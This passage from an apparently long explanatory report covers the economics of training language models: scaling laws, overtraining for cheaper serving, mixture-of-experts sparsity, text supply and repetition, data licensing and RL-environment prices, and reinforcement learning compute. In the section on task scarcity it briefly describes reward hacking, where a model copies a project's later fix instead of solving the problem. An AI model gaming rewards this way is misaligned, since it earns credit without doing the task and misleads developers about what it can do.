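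*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes et al., 2024) found a closer link between loss and task performance across 47 models trained for the study, with up to 6 billion parameters. Loss predicted the average score on a large set of tests well, and the same fall in loss raised the score more when the loss was already low. Task performance may therefore improve more steadily than the loss column suggests. The link was less consistent within single categories of test, partly because small models scored no better than chance on many tasks.

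Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. Magic puts its compute advantage over DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 21 times on mathematics papers but 127 times on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Two models with the same average loss can therefore differ greatly on the text that matters to a particular user. A model's loss also does not show whether it can complete a task. Raschka (2026) makes this distinction in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, but finds that the base-model losses OpenAI has published track the models' perceived performance remarkably well.

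### Why developers train smaller models for longer

The Chinchilla split gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a model that processes T tokens for its users needs this much compute over its lifetime:

lifetime compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

Sardana and colleagues ask which N and D reach a chosen loss with the least lifetime compute. Adding 1% to the parameters raises both parts of the bill by 1%, while adding 1% to the training tokens raises only the first part. Parameters therefore have to reduce the loss by more than tokens do to be worth their cost. At the minimum:

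α × A ÷ N^α = (1 + T ÷ 3D) × β × B ÷ D^β

With no users, T is zero and this condition gives the Chinchilla split. As T grows, the left side must become larger relative to the right, which means fewer parameters and more training text. No simple formula gives N and D, but a computer can find them easily.

The model in the 10²⁴ row of the table has 96 billion parameters and trains on 1.7 trillion tokens. If it will process 10 trillion tokens for users, the model that reaches the same loss with the least compute for training and serving combined has about 48 billion parameters and trains on 4.3 trillion tokens, or about 90 per parameter. Training this smaller model takes 25% more compute, but serving it takes half as much, so the total falls by 24%.

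The savings can be larger in money than in compute. Sardana and colleagues considered a service that would process 2 trillion tokens with a model as good as a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. The Chinchilla model would use only 1.3% more FLOP than the best choice but cost 36% more, because they assumed that chips reach 50% utilisation in training and only 1% when generating text. A busy service can get well above 1% by processing many requests together, so 36% is probably too high for a popular product.

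The trend in open models fits this argument. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter as deliberately overtrained so that they can be small and cheap to run.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher (2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
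| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 172 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion active, 671 billion total | 14.8 trillion | 400 active, 22 total |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion active, 1.6 trillion total | 33 trillion | 673 active, 21 total |

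Llama 3 8B is an extreme case. According to the corrected formula, Meta could have reached the same loss with less than a fifth of the training compute by using a 34-billion-parameter model. But the larger model would need about four times as much compute to generate each token, so the smaller one uses less compute overall after about 11 trillion tokens of use. Meta's data and methods differ from DeepMind's, so these figures are only illustrative.

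They also rely on the formula at ratios far beyond those at which DeepMind tested it. Sardana and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and its loss was still falling at the end. But when they fitted the formula only to runs with 100 tokens per parameter or fewer, it overestimated the benefit of additional text. One possible reason is that the formula adds the two penalties, so extra text reduces the loss by the same amount however small the model is. *Skaling* (2026) tests a law in which the benefit of text depends on model size, as it did in one of Kaplan's formulas. This law had lower errors than the Chinchilla formula in most tests. In one test of extrapolation far beyond the fitted data, its errors were about a sixth as large, but in another the two laws did about equally well.

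A developer also has to guess demand before training starts, and the extra training is wasted if the model attracts few users. Reinforcement learning strengthens the case for a small model, because generating rollouts also requires inference, which the developer pays for even if no one uses the finished model.

### Scaling laws for mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts, the total and the number active for each token, but the Chinchilla formula uses only one. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 673 tokens per active parameter, but only 21 per parameter overall. The second figure is close to Chinchilla's ratio, but this doesn't show that DeepSeek chose the best split between model size and data, since DeepMind derived the ratio from models that use all their parameters for every token. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*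 (2026) argues that scaling laws for those models do not apply when the two counts differ.

Newer laws therefore include sparsity, the share of the model that stays inactive for each token. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) sets out one by Abnar and colleagues, which measures sparsity S as the share of inactive experts:

L = a ÷ N^α + b ÷ D^β + c ÷ (1 − S)^λ + d ÷ ((1 − S)^δ × N^γ) + e

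The first two terms and the constant e serve the same purpose as in the Chinchilla formula. The third term is a penalty for high sparsity, and the fourth lets the effect of sparsity depend on model size. The 2025 paper proposes a more detailed law and reports a better fit, but it compares the two laws only on its own experiments.

High sparsity is still worthwhile because inactive parameters add almost nothing to the FLOP count. For *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026), Sarkar, Tang and Zha trained models at Amazon with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters. Their fitted law predicted that sparser models would have lower loss for a fixed number of FLOP, up to 98.5% inactive parameters, the highest sparsity they tested. *Holistic Scaling Laws*, however, cites a 2022 study in which the benefits fell sharply beyond 256 experts, and notes that the gains differ widely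 between tasks.

In Amazon's experiments, hardware limited how sparse a model could usefully be. All the parameters have to fit in the chips' memory, and sending tokens between chips to reach the right experts lowers utilisation. Sarkar and colleagues calculated what four servers with Nvidia B200 chips could train in five days. Beyond 96% sparsity, the servers could not deliver the planned FLOP in that time. The best model for this hardware was less sparse than one chosen by FLOP count alone, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest model.

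Developers can't simply enlarge a good small model in proportion, because the best way to divide compute within the model also changes with scale. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) finds that the expert layers should get more compute relative to attention as the budget grows, and that this shift is faster in less sparse models.

DeepSeek-V3, gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4-Pro leave 94% to 97% of their parameters inactive for each token. That is most of the way to the sparsest models Amazon tested, and going further would save little arithmetic unless developers can also keep the chips busy.

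## What training data costs and what happens when text runs short

A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 50 trillion tokens of text under the Chinchilla formula. Developers have taken most of their text from public web pages at little cost, but the supply of good pages is limited. Much of the data for post-training, by contrast, does not exist until a developer pays someone to make it.

### How much text there is

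Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public text written by people. The figures here are from their 2024 revision. They started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the team's median estimate was 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The least certain number is the page count, which could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

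Much of this text is spam, boilerplate or otherwise not worth training on. The team assumed that 10–40% of deduplicated web text is good enough, which leaves roughly 50 trillion to 200 trillion tokens. Developers can also train on the same text more than once, which the team counted as multiplying the supply by three to five. This gives an "effective stock" of about 400 trillion tokens, only about a quarter of which is distinct text.

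The largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. The team combined this trend with a forecast of available compute and predicted that a single run would use the whole effective stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028. It could happen a year earlier if developers train small models for longer than the Chinchilla split requires. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier version of the forecast, in which high-quality English text would run out by 2024.

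The token counts that developers have published since then can be compared with the forecast. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) gives the count for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives the one for Qwen3. The others come from the developers' own reports: *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4*, *K2-Horizon* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026) and the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). (The three models with K2 in their names are unrelated.)

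| Model | Year | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Qwen2.5 | 2024 | 18 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 15.5 trillion |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | 36 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 trillion |
| K2-Horizon, smaller models | 2026 | 22 trillion |
| Motif 3 | 2026 | 12.5 trillion |
| A.X K2 | 2026 | 8.2 trillion |

If training datasets had grown 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, they would have reached 36 trillion in 2025 and 86 trillion in 2026. Qwen3 matched the 2025 figure, but the largest count in the table for 2026 is less than half of 86 trillion. Differences between tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, explain little of this shortfall. Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens, for example, would be just over 15 trillion with other developers' tokenizers.

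Training sets would have to grow about 12-fold from DeepSeek's in two years to use up the effective stock in 2028. Open models are therefore not on course to use it up by the median date. The largest closed models may be closer, but their developers don't publish token counts. The slowdown doesn't prove that good text has become scarce. Developers could equally have found that better data or more reinforcement learning was a better use of their compute. DeepSeek's corpus held more than 32 trillion tokens, so V4-Pro made only about one pass through it.

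### Training on the same text again

A developer that runs short of new text can repeat the text it has. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to find out how much this helps. One model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its final loss was only 0.5% higher than when it was trained for one pass over 178 billion different tokens.

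The team extended the Chinchilla formula to cover repetition. In place of D, the number of tokens processed, they used a smaller number of effective tokens:

effective tokens = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R ÷ R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant that the team estimated at about 15. Under this formula, a token on its Rth repeat is worth e^(−R ÷ 15) of a new one, which is 82% on the fourth pass (R = 3) and 37% on the sixteenth (R = 15). However many times a data set is repeated, it is worth at most about 16 times its size in new tokens.

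Suppose a developer has 16 trillion good tokens. If it trains on them once, the best model size is about a trillion parameters, and training takes 10²⁶ FLOP. With more compute, the developer can make more passes over the data and enlarge the model in the same proportion, so compute grows with the square of the number of passes.

| Passes | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Average value of a repeated token | Compute (FLOP) |
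|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 trillion | 16 trillion | | 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 32 trillion | 31 trillion | 97% | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 4 | 64 trillion | 60 trillion | 91% | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 8 | 128 trillion | 105 trillion | 80% | 6.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 16 | 256 trillion | 168 trillion | 63% | 2.6 × 10²⁸ |

Four passes over the same text let a lab use 16 times the compute, which would cost about $2.6 billion instead of $160 million at DeepSeek's prices. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the loss falls by 0.024, and entirely new text would have lowered it by only another 0.0005. This estimate is slightly too favourable, because the team's full formula also discounts parameters beyond the best number for the unique text, and discounts them more steeply than repeated tokens. The team therefore recommends using more of any extra compute for additional passes than for a larger model.

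In the team's most extreme test, with only 100 million unique tokens, reaching the lowest loss took about 7,000 times as much compute as training the best one-pass model. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that extra compute stopped helping much sooner. For 500 million unique tokens, they predicted the lowest loss at 5.3 passes and 164 million parameters, which is only about 40 times the compute of the best one-pass model. Beyond that point, extra compute made the loss worse.

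In Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, the value of a repeated token never falls below zero, so the formula can't account for repetition making a model worse. In about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could check, the model ended up worse than one that had seen the same text once. They also measured the value of repetition by finding how much new text would have produced the same loss. On the second pass, a token was worth 87–102% of a new one. The average value of repeated tokens dropped to half after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. Developers who train small models for a long time can therefore repeat their data more.

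In both papers, a few passes over the same text do little harm, but the results differ for further repetition. Chai and Xiong's largest models had about 2 billion parameters, so neither paper shows how much repetition a trillion-parameter model can tolerate. Repeating each block of text several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats out.

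### Stretching the supply

Filtering makes a data set smaller but can make it more useful. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the quarter of a web data set that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best. A model trained for almost two passes over that quarter did better on 19 language tasks than one trained on the same number of unfiltered tokens. Removing near-duplicates did not help in the same test. Villalobos and colleagues consider the gains from careful selection modest overall, and cite an experiment in which selection helped less than tripling the amount of data.

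Computer code can replace some missing text. Muennighoff and colleagues filled half of an 84-billion-token training set with Python code and found no drop in the average score on language tasks, but scores fell quickly when they added more code. They calculate that a developer could get eight times as many useful tokens by doubling its data with code and training on the result four times. Most frontier developers would gain less than this because they already train on a lot of code. Developers can also recover text from scanned documents. SK Telecom, the South Korean company behind A.X K2, uses a model that reads images to extract text from PDFs.

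Labs can also have a language model rewrite good text in different words. The developers of Kimi K2 compared this with plain repetition by testing models on factual questions. A model trained on the original text ten times reached 23.8% accuracy, while one trained once on each of ten rewritten versions reached 28.9%. Both models processed each passage about ten times, so the gain came from the varied wording.

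Developers also use models to write entirely new material. About 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's 22 trillion tokens are synthetic, and nearly 17% of the corpus consists of attempts at problems with the reasoning written out. The team did not check most of the mathematical solutions or run the generated code, because they decided that strict checks would discard too much data and make it less varied. They removed only text with obvious faults, such as endless loops and answers that broke off early. In the team's experience, the main problem with synthetic text at this scale is that it settles into a few repeated patterns.

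The best-known objection to synthetic data is model collapse. A model trained on another model's output tends to lose the rarer parts of what people write, and over several generations of such training, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments that found this, and others in which mixing human and synthetic text reduced the problem. In mathematics and programming, developers can also discard wrong answers automatically, which adds information the model did not have. Olmo 3's mid-training, which included a lot of model-written material, shows how large the gains can be, although the team had aimed some of that data at the tests.

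Collapse is therefore a risk when models train on carelessly or repeatedly copied text, but developers don't need to avoid synthetic data altogether. DeepSeek guards against collapse by filtering mass-produced and templated pages out of its web data. Developers still can't be sure how far unchecked synthetic text can replace human writing, especially in subjects where they can't quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

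Images and video add less training data than their file sizes suggest. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that all the images on the web are worth about 300 trillion text tokens and all the video about 1,350 trillion, which they think is too little to end the shortage. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that training on text and images together improved the model's handling of both. That is a reason to include images, but it doesn't show how much text they can replace. Private messages and posts on closed platforms might supply another two quadrillion tokens, but using them would seriously harm privacy and delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

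### What developers pay for text

Some owners of text now charge for it. Reddit disclosed in its 2024 IPO filing that it had signed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million over two to three years. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's five-year agreement with News Corp, which owns the Journal, could be worth more than $250 million.

Taking text without permission has cost more. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement covered roughly 500,000 books at about $3,000 each. If an average book has 100,000 words, that is about $22,500 per million tokens. By comparison, DeepSeek's chip time for pre-training V3 cost about 36 cents per million tokens.

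No developer could afford a full training set at the settlement rate, since 33 trillion tokens would cost about $740 billion. But the payment was compensation for piracy, and a licence or a purchased copy is far cheaper. The judge in the case had earlier ruled that training on books Anthropic had bought and scanned was fair use, which doesn't require the author's permission, though other courts may decide differently.

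Paying people to write new text for pre-training would be just as impractical. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

### Buying post-training data one task at a time

Post-training needs much less data than pre-training. The developers of Olmo 3 used 5.93 trillion tokens in pre-training and 45 billion in post-training, less than 1% as many, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). Because post-training uses so little data, a developer can pay far more for each piece.

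Some training data comes from experts such as doctors, lawyers, accountants and programmers, who write problems and sample answers, correct a model's attempts, or write rubrics, which are lists of what a good answer must contain. A rubric lets another model grade work that has no single correct answer, such as a legal memo. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that developers hire these experts through contractors such as Surge, Mercor and Handshake, usually for at least three months. Scale AI, one of the largest contractors, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024. Several developers stopped using it after Meta absorbed most of the company, because they did not want Meta to see what data they were buying. Kourabi and Patel believe Surge now has revenue of close to $1 billion a year.

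Developers also buy RL environments. An environment might be a copy of a shopping site, a spreadsheet program or a software project, with tasks for the model to do and a program that scores the result. A copied website can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one.

Nobody publishes a price list, but Barber and Denain collected prices for Epoch AI from 18 people at AI companies and at start-ups that sell environments. Their sources are anonymous and some are sellers, but buyers and sellers gave similar prices for tasks.

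| Purchase | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Typical contract | $300,000 to over $1 million, often per quarter |
| Exclusive use | 4 to 5 times the normal price |

Kourabi and Patel, who give the price for a simple website, report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these sites to train its ChatGPT agent. Even 500 would cost only about $10 million, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models. Tasks cost more in total because developers need far more of them and have to keep replacing them.

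Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, partly to encourage competition and lower prices. They think OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall, and is building its own team to avoid paying suppliers' margins. Google already owns products such as Docs and Sheets, so it has less need to buy copies of office software.

### Data spending compared with compute

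In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. The amount it actually spent is not known. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), and nearly $10 billion more in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A billion dollars is about 5% of the total for those nine months. The share would be higher if the total excluded the compute that Anthropic uses to serve customers. OpenAI was expected to spend about $19 billion on research compute alone in 2026, so Barber and Denain conclude that spending on compute is still far larger than spending on environments.

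The two costs are much closer for a single task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate what it costs to train on one. They assume that the model makes 64 attempts, that each attempt uses 500,000 tokens, and that a million tokens cost $15, the price xAI charged for Grok 4's output:

64 × 500,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480

If the developer uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. They argue that saving money on a task that will use so much compute makes little sense, because a bad task wastes all of that compute.

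All three work at Mechanize, which sells expensive, carefully made tasks, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Their estimate is also probably high. It uses a retail price, which includes xAI's profit, and assumes attempts five times as long as was typical when they wrote. With attempts of 100,000 tokens, the total would be $480. That weakens the argument for expensive tasks, because a task that costs $1,000 to make would then cost more than the compute that could be wasted on it. Filling a run with tasks that cost only a few dollars each would still make little sense.

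Data can be a small part of a company's budget and still a large part of the cost of reinforcement learning. At $1,000 each, a million tasks cost $1 billion. Training on all of them would take roughly $480 million to $2.4 billion of compute at these rates, so the tasks would make up between 30% and two thirds of the combined cost. The rest of the company's compute goes to pre-training, experiments and customers.

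### Why good tasks stay scarce

Spending more money doesn't produce proportionally more good tasks, because most candidates are unusable. SWE-rebench, a project that turns real software changes into coding tasks, started with 450,000 changes from the code-sharing site GitHub and produced 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5%. A change qualified only if it came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it, and if it broke nothing that had worked. DeepSeek, a leading developer, used a similar number of coding tasks from GitHub, 24,667, to train V3.2. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers have acquired failed start-ups just for their private code, which can be turned into new tasks.

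A task also has to be hard to cheat on. In one common failure, the model looks ahead in a project's history and copies the fix the programmers eventually made. Training then rewards the model for finding the answer instead of solving the problem. Barber and Denain's interviewees named such cheating, known as reward hacking, as their main concern, and one founder said that preventing it takes many rounds of checking.

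Difficulty is another constraint, since a model learns as little from a task it always solves as from one it always fails. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Suppliers have to keep making harder tasks as models improve. Developers can't make up for a shortage of tasks by repeating them as freely as they repeat text. Mechanize reports that a typical run uses each task only a couple of times.

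The founders Barber and Denain spoke to said that hiring experts is the easier part. It is much harder to manage hundreds of contractors, make sure they aren't using a language model to do the work, and find people who can recognise a bad task. One founder said this was the only thing keeping the company from selling more.

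## What reinforcement learning adds and what it costs

In pre-training, the text already exists and the chips only have to process it. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from a task only by attempting it, so it has to generate its own training material. It writes hundreds of attempts at a time and has to write more after each update. Generating these attempts takes up most of the chip time.

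### One step of training

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical set-up in detail. The team, from Meta and several universities, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. Each step went as follows:

1. The model made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems. This gave 768 rollouts of up to about 14,000 tokens, most of which the model could spend on reasoning before its answer.
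2. An automatic checker gave each rollout a reward of 1 if the final answer was correct and −1 if it was wrong.
3. The software worked out each rollout's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the other attempts.
4. The training chips made the tokens in above-average rollouts more likely and those in below-average rollouts less likely, then sent the new parameters to the chips that generate rollouts.

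Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, give the usual formula for the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ (group standard deviation + a tiny constant)

A group is all the attempts at one problem. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so if the model makes a mistake and then recovers, training reinforces the mistake too.

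When all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero, and the compute spent on the group is wasted. This happens often when tasks are too hard or too easy. At a success rate of 2%, about 72% of groups of 16 contain no success. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, trained the open model GLM-5 on programming tasks and found that it solved 55% of them on every attempt.

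### Counting the FLOP

Suppose the rollouts in Khatri and colleagues' set-up average 10,000 tokens, which makes 7.68 million tokens per step. At 2 FLOP per parameter to generate a token and 6 to train on it, a step needs:

generation: 2 × 8 billion × 7.68 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

update: 6 × 8 billion × 7.68 million ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The total is about 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, only a third more than pre-training would need for the same number of tokens. A program that checks answers adds almost no compute, but a model that grades them can add a lot. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) compared ways of dividing compute in small experiments of around 10¹⁶ FLOP each. The best runs spent about 72% of their compute on updates when they used simple scoring rules, and about 44% when a separate model graded each step of the reasoning.

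Generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic in this count, but Khatri and colleagues used 64 of their 80 chips for it and the other 16 for training. If both groups of chips were equally busy, each training chip did 12 times as much arithmetic as each generating chip.

Their runs took roughly 1,500 chip-hours for the first 1,000 steps, or 5,400 chip-seconds per step. Each chip therefore averaged about 90 trillion FLOP per second. Nvidia rates these chips, from its GB200 systems, at about 2,500 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit arithmetic, so utilisation was under 4%. If every rollout had reached the length limit, utilisation would still have been about 5%.

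### Why the chips spend so much time waiting

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the parameters from memory. At 16 bits each, 8 billion parameters take up 16 gigabytes, which an H100 needs about 5 milliseconds to read. In that time it could do about 300 times as much arithmetic as one token requires. Training avoids this problem because the whole text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters.

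Generating many rollouts together is more efficient because the chip can use each reading of the parameters for all of them. But each rollout needs its own cache, a record of its earlier tokens that grows with every new one. The caches limit how many rollouts fit on a chip, and the chip has to read them repeatedly. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies this memory traffic as the main limit on speed and notes that generating the rollouts for one step of a 32-billion-parameter model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes.

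Rollouts also differ greatly in length. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports that in a test of a 7-billion-parameter model, 99% of rollouts finished within 30 seconds, but the last one took about 88. In the larger runs behind *BatchGen* (2026), with 256 rollouts on 16 chips, the last eight or fewer took up 30–80% of the generation time, leaving most of the chips idle.

Generation usually takes more than half of each step. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% of step time on ordinary requests and 58% on requests that needed longer reasoning, and they cite earlier measurements ranging from 70% to over 90%. *ROSE* (2026) puts it above 70% for tasks in which the model takes a series of actions.

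Developers can reduce the waiting by overlapping training and generation. The generating chips switch to the new parameters partway through a rollout, so an older version of the model has written part of each one. Training still works with a few steps of delay but becomes unstable if the rollouts are too old. Developers can also move the slowest rollouts to idle chips or cut some of them off. *TAILROLL* (2026) does both. Before these changes, generation took 1,946 of the 3,135 seconds in a step with rollouts of up to 16,000 tokens. The changes shortened the whole step by 22%.

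Large runs still waste a lot of chip time. Chen and colleagues trained a 235-billion-parameter model on programming tasks, with 192 chips generating rollouts and 64 training on them. They discarded 60% of the rollouts they started, mostly to avoid waiting for slow ones, but the training chips were still idle 30% of the time. Utilisation was 10.5% on the training chips and at most about 5% across all the chips, even if the discarded work counts in full.

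These measurements are relevant to a discrepancy in a widely used cost model. In the main text of their analysis, Denain and Wu assume that utilisation in reinforcement learning is 5–20%, but in the appendix they assume 1–10%, without explaining the difference. The last column of the table below applies both ranges to H800 chips at $2 per hour.

| Workload | Assumed utilisation | Cost of 10²⁴ FLOP |
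|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 15–35% | $1.6 million to $3.7 million |
| Reinforcement learning, main text | 5–20% | $2.8 million to $11 million |
| Reinforcement learning, appendix | 1–10% | $5.6 million to $56 million |

Utilisation in the two experiments above fits the appendix better. Frontier labs may achieve higher utilisation with their own software, but they don't publish measurements. A comment on the LessWrong forum post *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of* concludes that FLOP counts become misleading once reinforcement learning takes up much of the chip time. A stage that uses 10% of a model's training FLOP could easily account for a third of its chip-hours.

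### An S-shaped scaling law

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to find out whether the gains from reinforcement learning are as predictable as those from pre-training. They measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, on 1,000 problems kept out of training. It followed an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, and C is the compute used so far. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. B was about 1.7 in the team's largest run, which used 100,000 chip-hours. With that value, the formula gives:

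| Compute relative to C_mid | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1 times | 2% |
| 0.5 times | 24% |
| 1 times | 50% |
| 2 times | 76% |
| 10 times | 98% |

In pre-training, each tenfold increase in compute still cuts the avoidable loss by about a third. In reinforcement learning, a developer that has already used ten times C_mid can gain almost nothing by continuing the same run.

The team fitted the curve to the first half of the largest run and got a ceiling of 64.5%. The second half followed the prediction closely. A power law, the type of curve used for pre-training, predicted that the model would eventually solve everything.

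The practical question is which choices raise the ceiling and which only help the model reach it sooner.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Calculate the model's final layer at 32-bit precision | Ceiling rises from 52% to 61% |
| Replace the older DAPO training objective with CISPO or GSPO | Much higher ceiling |
| Allow rollouts of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | Higher ceiling, slower start |
| Use more problems in each step | Higher ceiling, slower start |
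| Train a larger model | Much higher ceiling |
| Overlap generation and training | Mainly faster |
| Change how losses are averaged or advantages scaled | Mainly faster or slower |
| Make more attempts at fewer problems, with the total fixed | Little difference |

The larger model was Llama 4 Scout, a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters. It beat the 8-billion-parameter model's best result using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Better pre-training can therefore improve the final result more than a longer reinforcement learning run on a weaker model.

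The division is less clear than it looks in the table. When the team combined the best choices into one recipe and then reversed them one at a time, the ceiling hardly changed. For example, the precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place, although it still helped Scout. The team also lists problem selection among the choices that mainly affect speed, yet in its own test, dropping problems that the model solved at least 90% of the time raised the ceiling.

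The curve comes from training one model on one set of problems, many of them repeated several times. The team left testing more or harder problems to future work. If new problems raise the maximum performance a model can reach, that would help explain why developers keep buying them.

### What o1 and o3 showed

OpenAI's early reasoning models kept improving as OpenAI used more compute. When it announced o1 in September 2024, OpenAI published two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. One showed accuracy rising with the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other with the compute used to answer each question. In both charts, each tenfold increase in compute added a similar number of percentage points. A chart from the launch of o3 in April 2025 showed accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% across the two models as training compute increased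 10,000-fold.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, used these charts in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* to argue that the returns to reinforcement learning are poor. He assumes that each straight line is the middle of a longer S-shaped curve. In the o1 charts, 100 times as much compute per answer raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much training compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the training line is about half as steep, he estimates that training compute would have to increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in compute per answer. At 33 points per 100-fold increase, the figure would be closer to 4,300-fold.

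Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold improves performance about as much as letting the model generate three times as many tokens. Comparisons of o1 with o3 on other tests fit this ratio. Ord adds that the comparison of o3 with GPT-5 would also fit if OpenAI had again increased reinforcement learning tenfold, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much it used.

Early increases in reinforcement learning were still cheap. If it starts at 1% of the cost of pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total training cost by only about 9%. Once it costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord concluded in November 2025 that developers might get another jump or two from cheap increases, and that further progress would then depend mostly on longer and more expensive answers.

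By his own ratio, more training could be worthwhile than this suggests. If ten times the reinforcement learning lets a model match its old performance with a third of the tokens, it cuts the cost of serving users by about two thirds. The extra training would save the developer money if serving the model would otherwise cost more than 13.5 times what it had already spent on reinforcement learning.

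Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the 10,000-fold figure rests on slopes read from a few points on charts with no numbers on their compute axes. The slope also depends on the training method, so the one in OpenAI's charts is not a fixed property of reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues' recipe improved more than twice as steeply as a common older one, and in their largest run, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain took only about five times the compute. That result can't be compared directly with o1, since their model was much smaller and its ceiling was 64.5%.

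### How much a model can learn from one rollout

Ord also argues that a rollout carries very little information. In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he compared the most a model could learn per token in each kind of training.

Picking one token out of about 65,000 takes 16 bits of information. A model that has learned to predict text already knows most of this, and Ord estimates that each new token gives it about 3 bits. This agrees with the scaling laws for pre-training, since a loss of 1.9 corresponds to 2.7 bits. In reinforcement learning, the model finds out only whether a whole rollout succeeded, which is at most 1 bit:

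pre-training: about 3 bits per token

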